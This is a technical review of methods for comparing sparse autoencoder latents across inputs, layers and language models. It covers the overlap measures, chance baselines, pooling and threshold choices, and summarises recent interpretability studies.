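# Comparing Sets of Sparse Dictionary Features Across Inputs, Layers and Models

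## Sparse dictionaries and what can be compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from the thousands or millions it has learned. Each component is called a latent, and the full list of them is the SAE's dictionary. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how this produces their behaviour.

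Researchers often compare SAE latents, for different reasons. Some want to know whether a finding replicates. If one SAE contains a latent for legal language, a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random initialization should contain a similar one. If it does not, any claim about the model that relies on that latent is weaker. Others want to follow a feature through a model's layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models and lists matching features across adjacent layers among the problems the collection may help with.

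Still others ask whether different training runs or different models learn the same features. The claim that they do is called universality. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took their results on universality as a hint that features exist beyond any single model. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, insights about one model may transfer readily to others if models converge on the same internal representations, but even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to the next if they share only broad algorithms. They find less support for the stronger version of universality, in which models share the same representations.

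### Activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main activation vector is a running total called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. An SAE usually takes vectors from one site as input, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the output of one MLP.

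The single numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. In a small one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition: the model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation vectors, so that many features share each neuron. This remains a hypothesis. It does suggest looking for directions instead of neurons, and Bricken and colleagues therefore approximated an activation vector $x$ as

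$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed vector, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ states how much of that direction the input contains. For their 512-number vectors they trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

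When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums can give the same $x$. Requiring sparsity narrows them down by allowing only a few nonzero weights.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector into weights, and the decoder turns the weights back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

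$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, one entry of the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Multiplying the row by $x$ and adding the bias entry gives the pre-activation, a number that is high when $x$ matches the pattern in the row. The function $\sigma$ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and its output for each latent is that latent's activation. The latent adds its activation times its column, called the decoder direction, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

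Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activations that are not sparse, and the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some designs add a further term to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers attach a description such as "legal language" afterwards, typically by reading the texts on which a latent fires.

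### Four rules for selecting active latents

SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$, which together decide how many latents are active and which ones.

The early design, which Bricken and colleagues used, combines the ReLU function with an L1 penalty. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The L1 penalty is the sum of all activations, so it grows with their size as well as their number, and it pushes even well-founded activations towards zero. As *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains, halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column halves the latent's penalty without changing the output. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder column at length one. A common length also matters for comparison, because without it the raw activations of two latents are on arbitrary scales.

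TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token position and zeroes the rest, so the designer directly sets L0, the average number of latents active at one position. The drawback is that a token carrying almost no information receives as many latents as a difficult one.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) lets the number of active latents vary between activation vectors. During training, BatchTopK pools a batch of $n$ vectors and keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations in the pool. In the paper's experiments, some vectors had a single active latent and others had more than 80. With pooling, whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated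 by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over a number of batches.

JumpReLU gives each latent $i$ its own threshold $\theta_i$, learned in training. A pre-activation above $\theta_i$ passes unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. The penalty is the number of active latents, so it does not shrink large activations. This number does not change when a threshold moves very slightly, so its gradient is zero and cannot be used to train the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this with a substitute gradient that acts only on pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, with widths (numbers of latents) from about 16,000 to a million and L0 targets between 10 and 150.

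The rules can produce different sets of active latents from the same pre-activations. Suppose three latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4 and −1.0. ReLU leaves the first two active. TopK with $k = 1$ leaves only the first active, and so does JumpReLU if the second latent's threshold is 0.5.

### Latents and features

Bricken and colleagues called the learned directions "features", and many papers still do, but the same word also refers to whatever the directions are supposed to capture. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to avoid this ambiguity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, also distinguish the two. They define a latent as a learned component of the SAE, consisting of an activation function and a decoder direction, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent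 may capture.

A latent certainly exists as a set of weights in a file, but the claim that it captures a feature is a hypothesis. Before calling a structure in activation space a feature, Barez and colleagues require evidence that its activation predicts the presence of a concept and that changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Even then, it may be only one of several representations of the concept. In their example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also be involved in refusal.

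A measured similarity between two latents is therefore a fact about two trained SAEs, and calling the latents the same feature requires a further argument.

### Two inputs, one dictionary

The easiest comparison is between two texts run through the same model and the same SAE. Every latent has an index, its position in the dictionary, and within one SAE that index always refers to the same encoder row, threshold and decoder direction. If latent 4,017 is active on both texts, the same component fired both times. Researchers can therefore list the active indices for each text and count how many the lists share, without first matching latents. The formulas for overlap build on that count. The selection rule must stay fixed, though, which rules out BatchTopK in its training form because a text's active latents then depend on the rest of the batch.

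### Two dictionaries at the same place in one model

When two SAEs read the same site in the same model and differ only in their random starting weights or width, their decoder directions are in the same space, so the angle between a direction from one and a direction from the other is meaningful. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* when they moved latents between SAEs of different widths without converting the directions.

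The indices do not carry over in this way. In a two-dimensional activation space, a dictionary A might have three latents: one for French text with direction (1, 0), one for questions with direction (0, 1), and one for English text with direction (−1, 0). Its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, its biases are zero, and it uses ReLU. A question in French produces the activation vector (2, 1). The pre-activations are 2, 1 and −2, ReLU turns the last into 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction. Dictionary B has the same three latents in a different order.

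| Index | Latent in A | Activation in A | Latent in B | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 2 | English | 0 |
| 2 | Question | 1 | French | 2 |
| 3 | English | 0 | Question | 1 |

B also returns (2, 1), and it agrees with A on every other input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The active indices are 1 and 2 in A, but 2 and 3 in B. Someone comparing indices would report that the dictionaries share one active latent out of three. In fact they share every latent, and the one match found by index is false, since index 2 is the question latent in A and the French latent in B.

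The same holds at any size. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the latents. Replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ turns the activations $f$ into $Pf$, and the decoder undoes the shuffle:

$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pf = W_{\text{dec}}f$$

Reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change its reconstruction if each latent keeps its weights and, for JumpReLU, its threshold. The L1 and L0 penalties don't depend on order either, so ordinary training favors no particular order, and the random starting weights determine it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also notes that two runs might learn the same dictionary under different indices. Its main SAEs have 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. Two identical dictionaries of that size, each in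 an independent random order, would share an average of 0.25 active indices per token.

Some training methods do impose an order on the latents, for instance by requiring the first ones to give a usable reconstruction by themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues report that one such method makes runs more consistent. An SAE can also inherit its order from another SAE. McDougall and colleagues started the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 from the finished SAEs for the base versions, and describe the two sets as directly comparable. Latents with the same index then at least share an origin, although further training may have changed what the chat latent does.

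To compare SAEs trained from separate random starts, we first have to pair their latents by direction or activation. Pairing corrects for differences in the order of the latents, but some latents may have no close match. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) illustrates this with a linear autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty. Rotating all its decoder directions together leaves every reconstruction unchanged but changes what each coordinate measures. Sparsity removes much of this freedom. If an input lies exactly along one latent's direction, with activation 1, then after a 45-degree rotation in the plane it takes two coordinates of size 0.71 to represent the same input, and the L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41. It is less clear how much freedom remains in a real SAE. Barez and colleagues note that the classical guarantees of a unique solution require nearly perpendicular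 directions, which large language models probably don't have.

### Dictionaries from different layers or models

Directions from different layers may not share a space in which they can be meaningfully compared. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout a model, so we can compute the angle between a direction at layer 5 and one at layer 20. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction may well keep its role across some layers. But later layers also use the output of earlier ones to compute what they add, so we need to test whether a direction still represents the same thing at layer 20 as it did at layer 5.

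Decoder directions are even harder to compare between two separately trained models. The models' activation vectors often differ in their number of dimensions, which leaves the angle between two decoder directions undefined. Having the same number of dimensions helps little, because the residual stream has no privileged axes. Barez and colleagues explain that rotating its coordinates preserves the computation, provided that the parts of the model that read and write it rotate too. Two models could therefore represent a feature in the same way but store it along unrelated directions.

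Latents from different dictionaries can still be compared by their activations. A latent's activations over a fixed set of texts form a list with one number per token. These lists have the same format across models if the models split the texts into the same tokens or the researcher aligns the tokens first. Researchers can also learn a common dictionary from the start. A crosscoder is an SAE variant with one set of latents that reconstructs the activations of several layers or models at once, using separate decoder directions for each, so an index refers to the same latent in all of them.

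## Comparing the features active on different inputs

A text's active set is the set of latents whose activation exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. For two texts run through the same model and SAE, the common overlap measures all start from the number of latents the active sets share and differ in what they divide it by. In the table, active set $A$ has 30 latents and active set $B$ has 120, including all 30 in $A$.

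| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | $\lvert A\cap B\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\cup B\rvert$ | 30/120 = 0.25 |
| Dice coefficient | $2\lvert A\cap B\rvert \,/\, (\lvert A\rvert+\lvert B\rvert)$ | 60/150 = 0.40 |
| Overlap coefficient | $\lvert A\cap B\rvert \,/\, \min(\lvert A\rvert,\lvert B\rvert)$ | 30/30 = 1 |
| Recall, with $A$ as reference | $\lvert A\cap B\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\rvert$ | 30/30 = 1 |
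| Precision, with $A$ as reference | $\lvert A\cap B\rvert \,/\, \lvert B\rvert$ | 30/120 = 0.25 |

Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard overlap. Dice is easier to interpret when the sets have the same size, because it is then the share of each set that is also in the other. For example, two such sets with a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 share two thirds of their latents. Precision and recall are useful when one set serves as a reference, such as the latents a researcher expects to see. Missing latents lower recall, and unexpected ones lower precision.

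The example has the highest Jaccard score possible for sets of these sizes, 30/120, because the intersection cannot be larger than the smaller set and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. A score of 0.2 would be low for two sets of 30, but here it is close to the maximum. The overlap coefficient can reach 1 for sets of any size, but it gives that score to any small set that happens to fall inside a large one. If $B$ contained half the dictionary, three latents picked at random would have a one in eight chance of scoring 1. Both measures are therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets.

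### Pooling over tokens

An SAE produces a separate set of active latents at each token position, but researchers mostly want to compare words, sentences or documents. The simplest way to combine these sets is to take their union, which contains every latent that is active on at least one token of the text.

The union grows with the length of the text. Suppose that $k = 32$ of $m = 16{,}384$ latents are active at each token and that every token draws them at random. After $T$ tokens, the expected size of the union is

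$$m\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{k}{m}\right)^{T}\right)$$

which is about 317 latents for ten tokens and 2,910 for a hundred. A ten-token text and a hundred-token text could then have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.11. Two unrelated texts of a hundred tokens, on the other hand, would have an overlap of about 0.10 by accident, a hundred times the value for two single tokens. Neighbouring tokens in real text share latents, so real unions grow more slowly, but length still affects them in both ways.

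Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared snippets of text token by token, because the union of the latents active across a snippet can include nearly the whole dictionary. For each token in one snippet, they found the token in the other snippet that shared the most active latents with it, and averaged these counts. They repeated this in the other direction and took the mean of the two results. Among 30,000 snippets from the Pile, a large text collection, the score produced groups of mathematics problems, news about political conferences, and encyclopedia entries listing the meanings of a name. All the encyclopedia snippets contained the phrase "may refer to", but the overlap was greatest on the names, which differed. The only evidence for the score here is that the groups look sensible to a reader. The score also depends on length, because a longer snippet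 offers more candidates for the best match, although cutting every snippet to 100 characters limits this effect.

Another option is to reduce each text to one small set of latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used only the final token, where attention may have gathered information from the whole sentence. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, discarded latents that are active very often in general text, and usually kept the ten with the highest averages.

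The two studies came to different conclusions about which method works better. Karne found that averaging and the final token ranked the comparisons in the same order, but only the final token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Shaheen and Mendelson, who wanted to recognise texts from outside a given subject area, got a more stable signal from pooling all the tokens. Both may be right for their purposes. The final token reflects what the model has computed by the end of the sentence, while an average also reflects topics and vocabulary from earlier in the text.

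Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared pooling methods by how well simple classifiers performed using the pooled activations. Summing each latent's activations over all tokens and counting the latent as active if the sum exceeded 1 did about as well as keeping the strongest latents at each token. Summing is therefore convenient for classification, but it is less suitable for measuring overlap between texts of different lengths, because the same weak latent can pass the cutoff in a long text, where more tokens add to the sum, and miss it in a short one.

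### The overlap expected by chance

An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated inputs would score. Suppose that each set contains $k$ latents drawn at random from $m$. Each latent in $A$ has a probability of $k/m$ of being in $B$ as well, so the expected intersection is $k^2/m$. The union is $2k$ minus the intersection, which gives

$$J \approx \frac{k^2/m}{2k-k^2/m} = \frac{k}{2m-k} \approx \frac{k}{2m}$$

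For $k = 32$ and $m = 16{,}384$, the expected intersection is 0.0625 latents and the Jaccard overlap is about 0.001.

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved a more general result for ecologists who compare the places where two species live. If one species occurs at each place with probability $p_1$ and the other, independently, with probability $p_2$, the expected Jaccard overlap is

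$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2-p_1p_2}$$

This is the probability that both species occur at a place, given that at least one does. Setting both probabilities to $k/m$ gives $k/(2m-k)$ again. Chung and colleagues subtract the expected value from the observed one, so a positive result means more overlap than expected by chance and a negative result means less. They also provide significance tests.

If we apply this to SAEs, latents take the role of places, and the formula gives every latent the same probability of being active. Real latents differ widely in how often they fire. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of all tokens, two unrelated tokens both activate it with probability $p_i^2$, so the expected intersection is

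$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

For a given average number of active latents, this sum is smallest when all the rates are equal. Any inequality raises the chance level, and it takes only a few frequent latents to raise it a lot. Suppose that 20 of the 16,384 latents are each active on half of all tokens. On average they supply 10 of the 32 active latents, and the other 16,364 latents supply the remaining 22. The expected intersection is then

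$$20 \times 0.5^2 + 16{,}364 \times \left(\tfrac{22}{16{,}364}\right)^2 \approx 5.03$$

The union is about $64 - 5.03 = 58.97$, so the Jaccard overlap is about 0.085, which is 87 times the value for equal rates. Almost all of the overlap comes from 20 latents that carry little information about any particular text.

Measuring the chance level is therefore safer than calculating it from $k$ and $m$. This can be done by scoring pairs of unrelated texts that otherwise resemble the real pairs. Karne paired sentences with unrelated ones of nearly the same length and found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.13. The SAEs had 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 were active on average, so the formula for equal rates gives at most about 0.0006. Part of the difference may come from using the final token, which is a full stop in most written sentences. Discarding frequent latents, as Shaheen and Mendelson did,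 lowers the chance level but also removes any genuine similarity those latents capture.

### Whether active sets add up

Adding a property to an input may deactivate some latents as well as activate new ones, so an active set can't safely be read as a list of the input's properties. Bolik and colleagues call that reading a bag-of-features view, and they first tested it in a toy model where they knew the true features.

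They generated artificial activation vectors in 50 dimensions from 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular feature directions, with each feature present in a fifth of the vectors. They trained ReLU SAEs on these vectors and recorded which latents were active for each feature alone and for each pair of features together. If the bag-of-features view holds, the latents active for a pair should be the union of those active for each of its features alone. Jaccard overlap, precision and recall between the pair's latents and this union were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The match was worst in narrow SAEs trained on ten features, where recall dropped but precision stayed close to 1, so pairs activated hardly any unexpected latents but failed to activate some expected ones.

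The result held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, provided that the SAE was wide enough. Scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were features, and rose sharply as the two numbers became comparable. In another version of the experiment, the feature directions came from a trained SAE for Gemma 3 270M. Wide SAEs again scored well and SAEs with about 200 latents scored worst, but the narrowest SAEs could also score well. Bolik and colleagues caution against counting the narrowest SAEs' high scores as a success, because an SAE with very few latents may activate the same ones for many different inputs. The sets then overlap regardless of what the inputs have in common.

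These experiments show that active sets can add up when activations are sums of independent directions, but they don't establish whether a language model's activations meet that condition.

### Human categories and typical members

Bolik and colleagues next asked whether overlap between active sets agrees with human judgements of similarity. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items are of a category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. They put each word into the same short sentence, took the union of the active sets over the word's tokens, and computed the Jaccard overlap between words. For comparison, they averaged the model's activation vectors over the same tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the averages.

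They then grouped the words by similarity and scored the groups against the human categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For Gemma 3 270M, the activation vectors scored 0.47 at their best layer, and the active sets scored between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the SAE. The gap was wider for GPT-2 Small (0.30 against 0.22) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.43 against 0.30). In the three largest Gemma 3 models, the best SAE scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the activation vectors, but picking the best of six SAEs per model gives the active sets more chances at a high score.

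Neither method reproduced the human typicality ratings. For most categories, the correlation between the human ranking and the ranking by Jaccard overlap was close to zero. But the Jaccard ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking by activation vectors at the same layer, so the overlap mainly reflects how similar the model's activations are.

Active sets may do worse in these tests partly because of how they are pooled across tokens. A word that the model splits into three tokens gets a larger union than a one-token word, whereas averaging vectors does not have this effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this measure than against the idea that latents correspond to human concepts.

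### Nouns that lose latents when adjectives are added

To test the bag-of-features view on real language, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five compatible adjectives (e.g. "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel"). They compared the sets of latents active at the noun, where attention can bring in information from the preceding adjectives. They measured the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active once adjectives are added (1 minus recall). A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so this share should be close to zero if adjectives only add latents.

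The loss of latents when adjectives were added was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and further adjectives added to it. The loss also increased with depth, reaching about 50% in the later layers with a single adjective. Some loss is inevitable in TopK SAEs, because every newly active latent displaces an old one. Most of the SAEs in the study don't have this constraint, but they also lost latents.

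Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers and found that up to about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M had been active there, mostly at the noun. At the layer where these latents were lost, about 80% had a pre-activation near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Something had apparently removed the component that used to activate them, without pushing the activation in the opposite direction. But the near-zero band extends up to the latent's threshold, so it also includes latents that only just failed to fire. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all such latents were in the negative range.

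One possible explanation is interference. Decoder directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding the latents for "yellow" could lower the pre-activation of a latent for "shovel". To test this, Bolik and colleagues took the activation vector at a noun and added random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions, scaled to the same length as the original vector. In the Gemma models, combinations with only positive weights produced losses as large as the real ones in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, whereas the real losses grew with depth. In the other model families, both positive and negative weights produced large losses. Since the real losses were similar in all the models, they concluded that interference may contribute but cannot be the main cause. The test is rough, because adding a random vector as long as the original does not closely imitate the effect of adding an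 adjective.

They also considered feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing because a more specific one fires in its place. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, are meant to reduce absorption, so they should lose fewer latents if absorption is the main cause. The losses followed much the same pattern in Matryoshka SAEs as in the others. This is evidence against absorption, but it isn't decisive, because all the Gemma SAEs in the study were Matryoshka SAEs and none of the others were, so the two types were never compared on the same model.

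The cause is still unclear. The lost latents scored slightly lower on an automatic test of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. Bolik and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that these latents depend more on context. The experiment compares bare nouns only with described ones, so it cannot separate the effect of a new property from the effect of any change in the preceding words.

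### The same sentence in different languages

Translations give us pairs of texts with the same meaning and almost nothing else in common. Karne compared 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, using SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so researchers can change the script without changing anything else.

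| Pair of sentences | What differs | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

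The last two rows matter most because their sentence pairs differ only in whether the two sentences mean the same thing. For sets of 15 latents, an overlap of 0.39 means about eight shared latents, and 0.13 means three or four. The four or five extra shared latents are evidence that some latents respond to content across languages. The same pattern appeared in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B with differently trained SAEs.

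The table also gives a rough scale for judging the losses that Bolik and colleagues found. If the sets have equal sizes, an English paraphrase loses about 23% of the original's latents, and a change of script loses about 16%. A 20% loss for a noun is therefore within the range of ordinary rewording, while a 50% loss is well beyond it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different token positions and mostly different SAEs.

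Even when two sets overlap substantially, individual latents may be unreliable. Karne selected latents that fired on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence and whose automatic descriptions referred to content. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. A researcher who relied on the English description of one such latent could miss the same content in Serbian.

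### Latents shared between languages

Researchers can also measure how often each latent fires in a large sample of each language, then count the languages in which it fires often. This doesn't require translations, but differences in subject matter between the samples can be mistaken for differences between languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied this method to Llama 3.2 1B and 15 languages. Their SAEs take the MLP output at every layer as input and have about two million latents in total. They considered only latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. They assigned each of these latents to every language where its firing rate was at least half its highest rate. 540 latents belonged to a single language, and most of these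 were in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by nine to fifteen were concentrated in the early to middle layers. These results cover only latents that are active in nearly every example of some language. The thresholds exclude latents for particular subjects, which are active in far fewer examples.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but read the input of each MLP and reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and later ones. They trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English as 20% to 90% of the text. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its distribution over languages, which is zero if the latent fires in only one language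 and highest if it fires equally often in all five. In the 12-layer models, average entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not require English to dominate the training data. A smaller, four-layer model did not show the pattern.

Harrasse and colleagues also report direct overlaps between languages. They found that about 77% of the latents specific to another language are also specific to English when English makes up 20% of the training text, and 84% when it makes up 90%. Among the other languages, the average overlap at the 20% level is 89%. It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the paper defines a latent as specific to a language if at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A latent could meet this condition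 for two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, which should almost never happen. The calculation must have differed from the printed definition, so the entropy profile is safer evidence of sharing.

Gallifant and colleagues tested whether shared latents are useful in practice. They trained classifiers to detect toxic text from the latents active on English examples, then applied the classifiers to other languages. The classifiers worked reasonably well on Spanish, Russian and German, though their accuracy was 15% to 20% lower than that of classifiers trained on the language itself. At least some of the latents that indicate toxicity in English must therefore also indicate it in other languages, but the results do not establish how many.

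### Testing an overlap by shuffling labels

The studies so far compare everything that is active on a text. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, were interested only in latents that respond to slang. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences with words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "sick" and "fire" in English. They ran them through Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of 131,072 latents at layers 9 and 20. For each latent and each language, they computed

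$$\Delta_i = P(\text{active} \mid \text{slang}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{literal})$$

and listed the 100 latents with the highest values. The three lists had 9 latents in common at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. About 30 more appeared in exactly two lists at each layer, and some 210 in only one, so most of the latents associated with slang were specific to one language.

Some of the 9 or 10 shared latents could be shared only because they fire often. A latent that hardly ever fires has a $\Delta_i$ near zero whatever the labels, so the top of each list consists mostly of latents that fire often, and these are partly the same in all three languages. The lists would therefore share more latents than random draws from the whole dictionary, even if no latent had anything to do with slang. For random draws, the expected number of latents shared by all three lists is $100^3/131{,}072^2$, or about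 0.00006.

Kialy and colleagues allowed for this by randomly shuffling the labels "slang" and "literal" within each language, recomputing the lists and counting the shared latents again. Shuffling breaks only the connection between latents and labels, so each latent's overall firing rate stays the same. Across 10,000 repetitions, the lists shared 0.74 latents on average, with a standard deviation of 0.90 and a maximum of 7. This chance level is more than 12,000 times higher than the value from the formula for random lists, but the observed overlaps still exceed every shuffled result.

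This rules out firing rates as the explanation, but the shared latents may not represent slang itself. The shuffle moves labels between different words, so it also breaks any connection between slang and particular words. For example, the data include a word for fire in both English and Hebrew. If that word occurs mainly as slang in both samples, a latent for fire could enter both lists. Shuffling labels only among sentences with the same target word would rule this out. A steering experiment makes it less likely that such coincidences explain the whole result. When Kialy and colleagues steered the model with the shared latents, the formality of its output changed in all three languages and in six others that were not used to select the latents.

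### Texts from one subject area

Overlap among texts on similar subjects also varies by layer. Shaheen and Mendelson took 1,000 texts from one domain, such as news or customer requests, and computed the average Jaccard overlap between all pairs at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Every text contributed the same number of latents, so unequal set sizes cannot affect the result. The overlap was low in the early layers, highest in the middle layers and lower again in the late layers.

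As Shaheen and Mendelson point out, this does not show that the shared latents are specific to the domain, because other texts might activate them too. They therefore listed every latent among the top ten for any text in the domain and scored new texts by their matches with the list. A typical text from inside the domain scored higher than one from outside in about 84% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead listed pairs of latents active in adjacent layers, the figure rose to 92%. The active sets therefore carry information about the domain, but a good part of it is in how they change from one layer to the next.

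The peak in the middle layers resembles the results for languages. In Karne's study, the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57. Comparing overlap across layers requires a chance level for each layer, because each layer has its own SAE, and the SAEs differ in how many latents are active and which ones are active often. Karne measured the overlap between unrelated sentences at every layer, which, unlike the average overlap within a single domain, makes it possible to distinguish a rise in shared meaning from a rise in chance overlap.

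## How activation thresholds change the active set

An overlap score counts active latents, so it depends on the threshold for calling a latent active. If an analyst counts every activation above zero, the SAE's own selection rule sets that threshold. The pre-activation threshold is zero under ReLU, a learned value for each latent under JumpReLU, and the $k$-th largest pre-activation under TopK. The TopK threshold varies by token, so a latent with a pre-activation of 1 may be active on a token where few latents have higher pre-activations and inactive on one where many do.

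The rules also differ in how weak an active latent can be. ReLU allows activations arbitrarily close to zero, which an analyst may not want to count. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 never has an activation between 0 and 0.5, so an extra cutoff of 0.1 changes nothing for it.

### Cutoffs added by the analyst

The simplest extra cutoff is a fixed value. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used two, 0.001 and 0.1, in an exploratory analysis in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). They ran original images, attacked images (altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) and randomly noisy images through an image classifier with SAEs. At each cutoff, they measured how much the original images' active sets overlapped with those of the other two groups. The noisy images provide a baseline, because any disturbance can push some latents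 across a cutoff. The paper presents the comparison as a lead for further work, so it doesn't settle how attacks change the active set at either cutoff.

For part of this analysis, they averaged each latent's activations over all patches of the image, so a high cutoff favours latents that are spread over the whole image. A latent with an activation of 5 on one patch out of a hundred and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.05, which passes the lower cutoff but fails the higher one. A latent with an activation of 0.2 on every patch passes both.

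A cutoff can also be set as a fraction of each latent's maximum activation. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) used a very low cutoff, 0.1% of the maximum, to examine latents with no close counterpart in the next layer. Relative cutoffs make strong and weak latents easier to compare, but each one depends on a single observation. If the cutoff is 20% of the maximum, a latent that usually has activations around 5 but once reached 50 must exceed 10, so it will almost never count as active. A larger sample can also raise the maximum but never lower it.

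Quantile thresholds are less sensitive to outliers. For example, an analyst might count a latent as active only when its activation is in the top tenth of its values. But most latents are inactive on nearly all tokens. If 32 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, so its 90th percentile over all tokens is zero. Computing the quantile over only the positive activations avoids this, but latents that fire often will still count as active more often than others.

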